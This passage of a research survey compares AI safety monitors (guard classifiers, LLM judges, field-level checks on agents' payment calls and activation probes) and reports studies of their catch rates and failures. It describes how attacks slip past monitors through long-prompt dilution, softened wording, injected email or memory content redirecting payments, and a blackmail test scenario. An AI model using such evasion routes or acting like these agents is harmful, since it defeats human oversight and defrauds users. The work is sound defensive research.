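Azure flagged no harmless prompts, but its catch rate was only 4 percent. Bedrock's false alarm rate varied widely. By the same conversion, it flagged about 62 percent of a second set of harmless look-alikes and 94 percent of a popular collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts.

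Kumar and colleagues argue that more security always reduces usability or speed. This fits GPT-4o fairly well, because step-by-step reasoning raised its catch rate, false alarms and response time. The claim doesn't hold across products, because GPT-4o with a short prompt caught far more jailbreaks than Llama Guard with no more false alarms and at a similar speed. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the best performers in the table, and the language models date from 2024.

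Reading the whole text doesn't prevent dilution either. When attacks were inside very long prompts, GPT-4o with a short prompt of its own caught only about 30 percent of them, and Llama Guard caught about 33 percent.

Newer classifiers can read both texts with less computation. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion parameters that reads the text together with the names of the categories it should check, and scores all the categories in one pass instead of writing out an answer. Its average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7, against 89.4 for the best of six guard models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and it responded up to 17 times faster. The developers ran this comparison themselves, but it suggests that joint reading doesn't require a large language model.

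LLM judges are still slow. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared five of them with Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for preset questions and writes no text. Jev took 0.7 seconds per decision, while the LLM judges took 4 to 24. But Jev flagged 27 percent of harmless requests, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the LLM judges. It also detected only 62 percent of phishing emails, while three of the LLM judges detected 77 to 81 percent. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so small differences are unreliable.

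### How reliable are the verdicts?

Two safety classifiers can agree often because most cases are easy or because they make the same mistakes, yet researchers often defend a classifier by showing that it agrees with another one. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) does this for Llama Guard 4, which agreed with GPT-5-mini on 84 percent of cases. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 catches 69 percent of unsafe cases, with a false positive rate of 11 percent and an F1 score of 61 percent, so only about 55 percent of its alarms were correct.

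Agreement between classifiers also matters less for research than for monitoring. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) measured how often a protected model complied with harmful requests. Three other classifiers agreed with the main one on 85 to 91 percent of individual responses, yet replacing the main classifier with any of them changed the overall compliance rate by at most 0.65 percentage points. Disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but not when a monitor has to decide whether to block a particular payment.

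LLM judges look less accurate when compared with human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked them against 6,442 human-verified samples from tests in which attackers try to make a model misbehave. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. Judges that look accurate on ordinary responses can fail here because attacks produce unusual text, and because some attacks generate many responses until one fools the judge. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a judge is on routine rewrites, but the cases a safety monitor sees may not be routine. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), the wording of the judge's prompt and the style of the response can also change a verdict.

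Classifiers with fixed categories have a different weakness, since some harms don't fit the categories. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three versions of Llama Guard on 669,280 prompts asking for misinformation. The newer versions flagged more than 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in most languages, but Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10 percent of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. An LLM judge is more flexible because a new rule can be added to its prompt, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

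### Checking the action itself

An agent that makes a payment has to call a tool with definite values, whatever its instructions said. A monitor can compare those values with approved ones and needs no similarity score. Suppose that the approved payment to Acme and the agent's proposed call look like this:

| Field | Approved | Proposed | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | send_payment | send_payment | Yes |
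| Recipient's account | ends in 4471 | ends in 4417 | No |
| Amount | 500.00 USD | 500.00 USD | Yes |
| Position | after approve_invoice | after approve_invoice | Yes |

The monitor blocks the call because the accounts differ, even though the two swapped digits would barely change an embedding. An amount of 5,000 would also fail the comparison. If the agent followed the rewritten instruction and paid before Dana's approval, the payment would be out of order, so this check would also catch the change from "once" to "before" that a text monitor might have missed.

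*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison of this kind to find which stored memory caused an agent to misbehave. In its example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, while another looks suspicious but is harmless, so scoring the memories by their text picks the wrong one.

DriftGuard therefore returns the agent to its state before the action, has a language model remove any harmful content from one memory, and lets the agent continue. A language model converts the original action and the new one into structured records. Fixed rules then compare the records for three kinds of difference:

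action changed = tool differs OR arguments differ OR execution differs.

"Arguments" includes recipients, filters and destinations, and "execution" includes missing calls and changes in order. The system also records whether cleaning the memory stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or rescued the task. It repeats each comparison three times and takes a majority vote.

This would be too slow for live use, since each memory needs its own rerun. Pan and colleagues ran the comparisons in advance and used the results to train a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts the risk of each memory before the agent acts. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the predictor caught 48 to 73 percent of the harmful memories, depending on the benchmark and the agent. It did better than every language model they prompted for the same task.

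Those figures measure the predictor, not the accuracy of comparing fields. Leaving the action labels out of the training made the predictor worse on all three benchmarks, which is some evidence that the comparison is useful. A payment monitor's task is easier than DriftGuard's because the tool call is already structured, so no language model has to extract it, and the approved values can come from the company's records.

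The monitor needs to get those values from a source the attacker can't change. If it takes Acme's account number from the same email that the agent read, an attacker can change both the payment and the value it is checked against. The monitor also has to treat "500" and "500.00" as equal, and it needs a rule for fields that can vary harmlessly, such as the payment's reference text. Without such rules, exact comparison causes false alarms, as an oversensitive encoder does.

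### Harm that leaves every field correct

Many tool calls contain a field with free text, such as the body of an email or a program to run. Exact comparison can confirm that an email goes to the right person, but a monitor has to read the email to tell whether it misleads them. Xu and Ounis happened to test this limit when they compared the evidence that each agent cited. The attackers cited real evidence and corrupted only the explanation, so comparing the citations gave an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.61 and caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

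An agent can also do harm using only permitted actions. It might pay Acme the approved $500 for an invoice that the agent forged, or make ten payments of $500 where the company expected one. A limit on the daily total would stop the repeated payments. The forged invoice is harder to catch because the tool, recipient, amount and order are all correct. The monitor would have to check whether Acme ever delivered anything.

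## Do a language model's activations keep what sentence embeddings lose?

A check on a payment may miss that the agent forged the invoice, but the language model behind the agent has processed the forgery. Its internal vectors, or *activations*, may hold evidence that the payment record lacks. An activation probe tests for that evidence, but it is worth using only if activations hold more information than a sentence embedding of the same text.

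### How a probe works

A transformer processes text in layers, each of which updates every token's vector. A probe usually reads the vectors from one layer near the middle. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), probes on the earliest layers did worst on new applications, while the middle layer's AUROC was within 0.08 of the best layer's in all six models.

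A linear probe gives the token with activation xⱼ the score

sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

and then combines the token scores into one score for the text. Developers fit w and b to texts that people or language models have labeled.

How the probe combines the scores matters when only a small part of a text is harmful. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 10 tokens that each score 5, while every other token scores −1. The mean is −0.94, so a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the passage, much as an averaged embedding hides a changed dose. The maximum is 5, which catches the passage, but one stray token with a score of 5 would also trigger the alarm in a harmless document. A compromise is to average the scores over a short moving window and take the highest average. With a window of 10 tokens, this gives 5 for the harmful passage and −0.4 for the stray token.

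An *attention probe* instead learns which tokens to count. With a second learned vector q, its score is

Σ exp(q · xⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(q · xⱼ).

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining scores. Attention weighting did best overall, but only slightly better than a plain mean. Using only the last token did consistently poorly.

A linear probe that averages its token scores has the same form as a linear classifier on a mean-pooled sentence embedding, because averaging the scores gives the same number as scoring the average vector. But the vectors differ because contrastive training pulls the embeddings of related texts together, while a chatbot learns to predict text and follow instructions, which it can't do well if it loses every "not". A probe can also read single tokens, which a sentence embedding has already merged.

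A weighted sum can't capture the effect of two features that matter only in combination. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds products of the activation's entries to the sum. The probe can skip these terms when the linear part already gives a clear answer. With some language models, the added terms improved accuracy on particular kinds of harmful prompts by up to 10 percent.

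Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway. In Llama-3.3-70B, each activation has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token. A separate judge with 12 billion parameters needs about 12 billion, over a million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues also put the difference at about six orders of magnitude.

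### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect *high-stakes* conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences, as with medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the six test datasets came from other sources. The probes' average AUROC was comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55 percent. Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it considerably.

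Real conversations are probably harder to classify, because GPT-4o also labeled the test cases and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. A conversation can also be high-stakes without being harmful, as when a parent asks a legitimate question about a child's medication dose.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The long test prompts surround a request with entire code repositories, and those in the harmless set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

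The table compares five probes with a language model that reads the prompt. The last column shows the error over nine tests, with false alarms on ordinary prompts weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
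| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest attention-weighted mean in a moving window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention-weighted mean, with long training prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean fails on long prompts for the same reason as in the small example above, and the moving window fixes most of the problem. Training on long prompts also works, but it made training take 22 times the resources.

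In Kramár and colleagues' own results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had a lower overall error than the probe they say beats every language model they tested, so "comparable" is a fairer description. The moving-window probe also missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14 percent for Flash, and 42 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 21 percent for Flash.

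The probe and Flash can be combined in a *cascade*, in which the probe passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either achieved alone, and one setting beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash, but it is clearly cheaper. Google has since deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in Gemini.

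### A probe trained on a million examples

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for a probe. The team built it at Reflection AI for the company's own model, Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running memory at every token, so each score also reflects earlier tokens. The team trained it on more than a million *chunks* of agents' work, each a single request, action or explanation that a language model had labeled.

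They set every monitor's threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe then caught 93.1 percent of the harmful chunks in new sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same chunks as text, caught 72.7 percent. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the system's output by only 0.6 percent with 64 simultaneous users.

They also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If every attack the probe flagged had been blocked, the success rate would have fallen from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

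Text monitors also did better in two other tests. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56 percent, while the three language models each flagged at most 0.09 percent. On single requests about cybersecurity, the probe caught slightly more harmful requests than Kimi K3 (78.7 against 75.5 percent) but flagged about twice as many harmless ones (5.7 against 2.9 percent).

These results make a good case for deploying the probe, but they don't show that activations hold more information than text does. The probe was trained on a million examples labeled under the same policy as the test cases, while Kimi K3 received only a written prompt. A text classifier or an embedding classifier trained on the same examples might have closed much of the gap.

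### When the monitored model is closed

Operators who use a commercial model through an outside service usually can't read its activations, but they can run an open guard model on the same text and probe the guard's activations instead. Narendra (2026) did this with four guard models to detect prompt injections in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*. The method stops the guard at a chosen layer and applies a linear classifier to the last token's vector, so the guard doesn't have to generate a verdict.

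Narendra tested each probe on collections of attacks and harmless texts that it hadn't trained on. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the guards' own verdicts and of the probes. A *direct* attack is in the user's message, and an *indirect* one is in material that the model retrieves, such as an email.

| Guard model | Direct: verdict | Direct: probe | Indirect: verdict | Indirect: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
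| Llama Guard 3 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 64.6% | 91.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 75.0% | 84.3% | 50.3% | 90.8% |
| Granite Guardian | 83.2% | 83.8% | 62.8% | 92.4% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 77.4% | 71.5% | 90.7% |

On average the probes gained 16.4 percentage points and ran about 3.3 times as fast. The gain averaged 29 points on indirect attacks and about 4 on direct ones. Narendra concludes that the guards detect injections internally but discard the signal when they produce a verdict.

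A simpler explanation is that each probe was trained on 3,000 labeled examples of the task, while the guards had learned mainly to recognize harmful requests from users. Narendra didn't include a text classifier trained on the same examples, which would have been the right comparison. The attacks and the harmless texts also came from different collections, so the probe could have benefited from differences in style. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* uses a stricter test that compares each attacked tool output with a clean copy of the same output.

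A probe on a guard model also takes more compute than one on the monitored model, because the guard has to run as well. Here each check took 49 to 87 milliseconds.

### Catching what the model would have refused

A monitor is most useful when it catches a harmful request that the model would otherwise answer. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how often this happens. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, from indirect to blunt, without changing its aim. Karne then sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

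Wording strongly affected whether the model answered. It answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Softer wording often still got harmful help. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in softer wording, 297 drew at least one response that two automated graders both rated as harmful help with the original aim.

Karne set each monitor to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. The table shows how many of the indirect requests the monitors caught.

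| Monitor | Among requests the model refused | Among requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

The last three use Gemma's activations. *Latent Guard* applies the two-centroid idea to them. It takes a text's cosine similarity to the average activation of known harmful prompts and subtracts its similarity to the average for harmless ones.

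The probes did better than all four text guards on the requests that the model refused anyway, but worse than three of them on the requests it answered. This weakness doesn't show up in AUROC, since the linear probe still scored 0.91 on the indirect requests. Combining monitors hardly helped, because they mostly missed the same requests.

Karne argues that the model and its monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. When the wording softens, the harm signal in the model's activations falls, so the model answers and a probe that depends on this signal doesn't flag the request. Catching a refused request does nothing to stop the harmful answers, though it may still have some value, for instance in identifying a user who keeps trying.

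Training can reduce the problem, at least for text guards. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings raised its catch rate on answered, indirect requests from 24 to 98 percent, but the guard then flagged 16 percent of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings cut these false alarms to 1.1 percent, with a catch rate of 89 percent. As with Akhi's encoded prompts, a style that appears under only one label in training becomes a shortcut for that label. Karne didn't try this remedy on probes.

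### Activations and embeddings trained on the same examples

Unlike the studies above, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared activations with sentence embeddings in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They trained classifiers on the activations of 15 open models and on sentence embeddings from mpnet, using the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. They then tested the classifiers on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests with misleading wording, such as harmful requests that use a persuasive excuse and harmless ones that contain a violent word.

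Mishra and colleagues used the models' own refusals as a baseline. The typical model refused 32.1 percent of the harmful requests and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones. They set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model had refused. The probes here read the last token of the user's instruction.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
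|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Linear classifier on word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, without this training | 0.811 | 39.5% |

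Activations and sentence embeddings performed about equally well. With only 500 examples of each kind, embeddings were slightly ahead (0.80 against 0.77). Activations had one clear advantage, on harmful requests with a persuasive excuse, where the linear probe on activations had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the linear classifier on embeddings. This advantage held for all 15 models but required the full training set.

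Probes also seemed to handle harmless requests with alarming words much better. But at a threshold set to exploit this advantage, the linear probe flagged 59 percent of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording, whereas the models themselves refused only 4 percent.

Moving Latent Guard to the last token before the model's reply raised its catch rate to 44 percent, well above the refusal's. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues tested whether a score follows the text or the particular model. For two models A and B, they take the requests that one refuses and the other answers. They let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's own refusals, define π_BA in the same way for B, and compute

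Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both scores depend only on the text, they rank the requests identically. A ranking that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 must predict B's with 0.3, and Π is 0. At the end of the instruction, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04, so its score mostly reflected the text. Just before the reply, its Π was 0.23, about half of the 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. Llama Guard 3 beat the refusal without access to the model, but every monitor that read activations and clearly beat the refusal also tracked the model's decision.

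A monitor of that kind reproduces the model's own decision early, so it can't serve as an independent check. Part of its advantage may also be an artifact of how Mishra and colleagues identified refusals, which was by searching for standard phrases. An audit of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered found only 13 responses that gave harmful help. Many of the extra requests the monitor caught were therefore probably ones the model had refused or evaded without using those phrases.

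They tested simple probes on single tokens, in models with at most 32 billion parameters. They did not test the attention, moving-window or recurrent probes that Google and Reflection AI use, so they could have missed a judgment about harm that is spread over many tokens.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is somewhat more favorable to probes. On XSTest, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. But at their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous.

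### The situation and the coming action

A probe would be especially valuable if it could detect a harmful action before the agent takes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) reports three failures to do so.

In a coding model, one direction in the activations separates a fine-tuned version from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. The score based on this direction didn't cross its alarm threshold in any of 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe answer that had already begun.

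Probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for predicting the model's future behavior reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area gave no gain on another in five of six combinations.

The last test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Two versions of the scenario began with the same text, and their activations were indistinguishable until the text first differed. This was inevitable, because the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token. For the same reason, no probe can predict an action whose cause hasn't yet appeared in the input.

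Other results are more encouraging. *Goal-Drift Probes* trained linear probes on an agent doing simulated household tasks and predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. This doesn't necessarily contradict Fomin and colleagues, because an agent about to fail may already be in a visibly bad situation. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, a linear probe on the activations from a model's written reasoning predicted unsafe final answers better than any monitor that read the reasoning as text. Probes may become more important because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

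### Negations, roles and doses

None of these studies tests the edits that defeat embedding-distance monitors. A direct test would give a probe and a sentence encoder the same minimal pairs, such as an instruction and a copy with "not" added, its two parties swapped, or 5 mg changed to 50 mg.

The closest evidence concerns negation. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested 16 language models on matched pairs of harmful and safe statements. In one dataset, the statements in each pair differ by a negation, such as a claim that some group is inferior and a claim that it is not. About half of the harmful statements and about half of the safe ones contain "not", so a probe that detected only that word would be right about 53 percent of the time.

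Their method builds on *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions opposite scores. Let p₊ and p₋ be the scores for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and let p̄₊ and p̄₋ be those for the harmful one. The *Contradiction Index* is

CI = p₊ · p̄₊ + p₋ · p̄₋.

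The measure is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 for acceptance and 0.08 for rejection, and the harmful one 0.11 and 0.89, the measure is 0.17. It rises to 0.5 when all four scores are 0.5.

The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75 percent accuracy in 28 percent of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in 1.6 percent of the layers in smaller models. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The index then differed by 0.322 on average, compared with 0.073 between two ways of writing the pairs.

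This is decent evidence that larger models' activations record how "not" changes a statement, not just that the word is present, but the signal was often weak. Even where accuracy was at least 75 percent, the median index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe that favors neither answer. The test also used pairs of statements about people rather than instructions, included no swapped roles or changed doses, and was not run on any sentence encoder.

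The indirect evidence is less promising for roles. Denning and colleagues' classifiers mostly failed to recover who did what to whom from language models' internal vectors. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 450 pairs of requests that share a topic, where the requested action makes one harmful and the other not. Mishra and colleagues report that the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on these pairs.

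The results of Denning and colleagues and of AlignSentinel suggest that attention weights may be a better place than activations to look for roles. An attention weight describes a relation between two tokens, while a probe on activations has to find that relation in a single token's vector or in an average of vectors.
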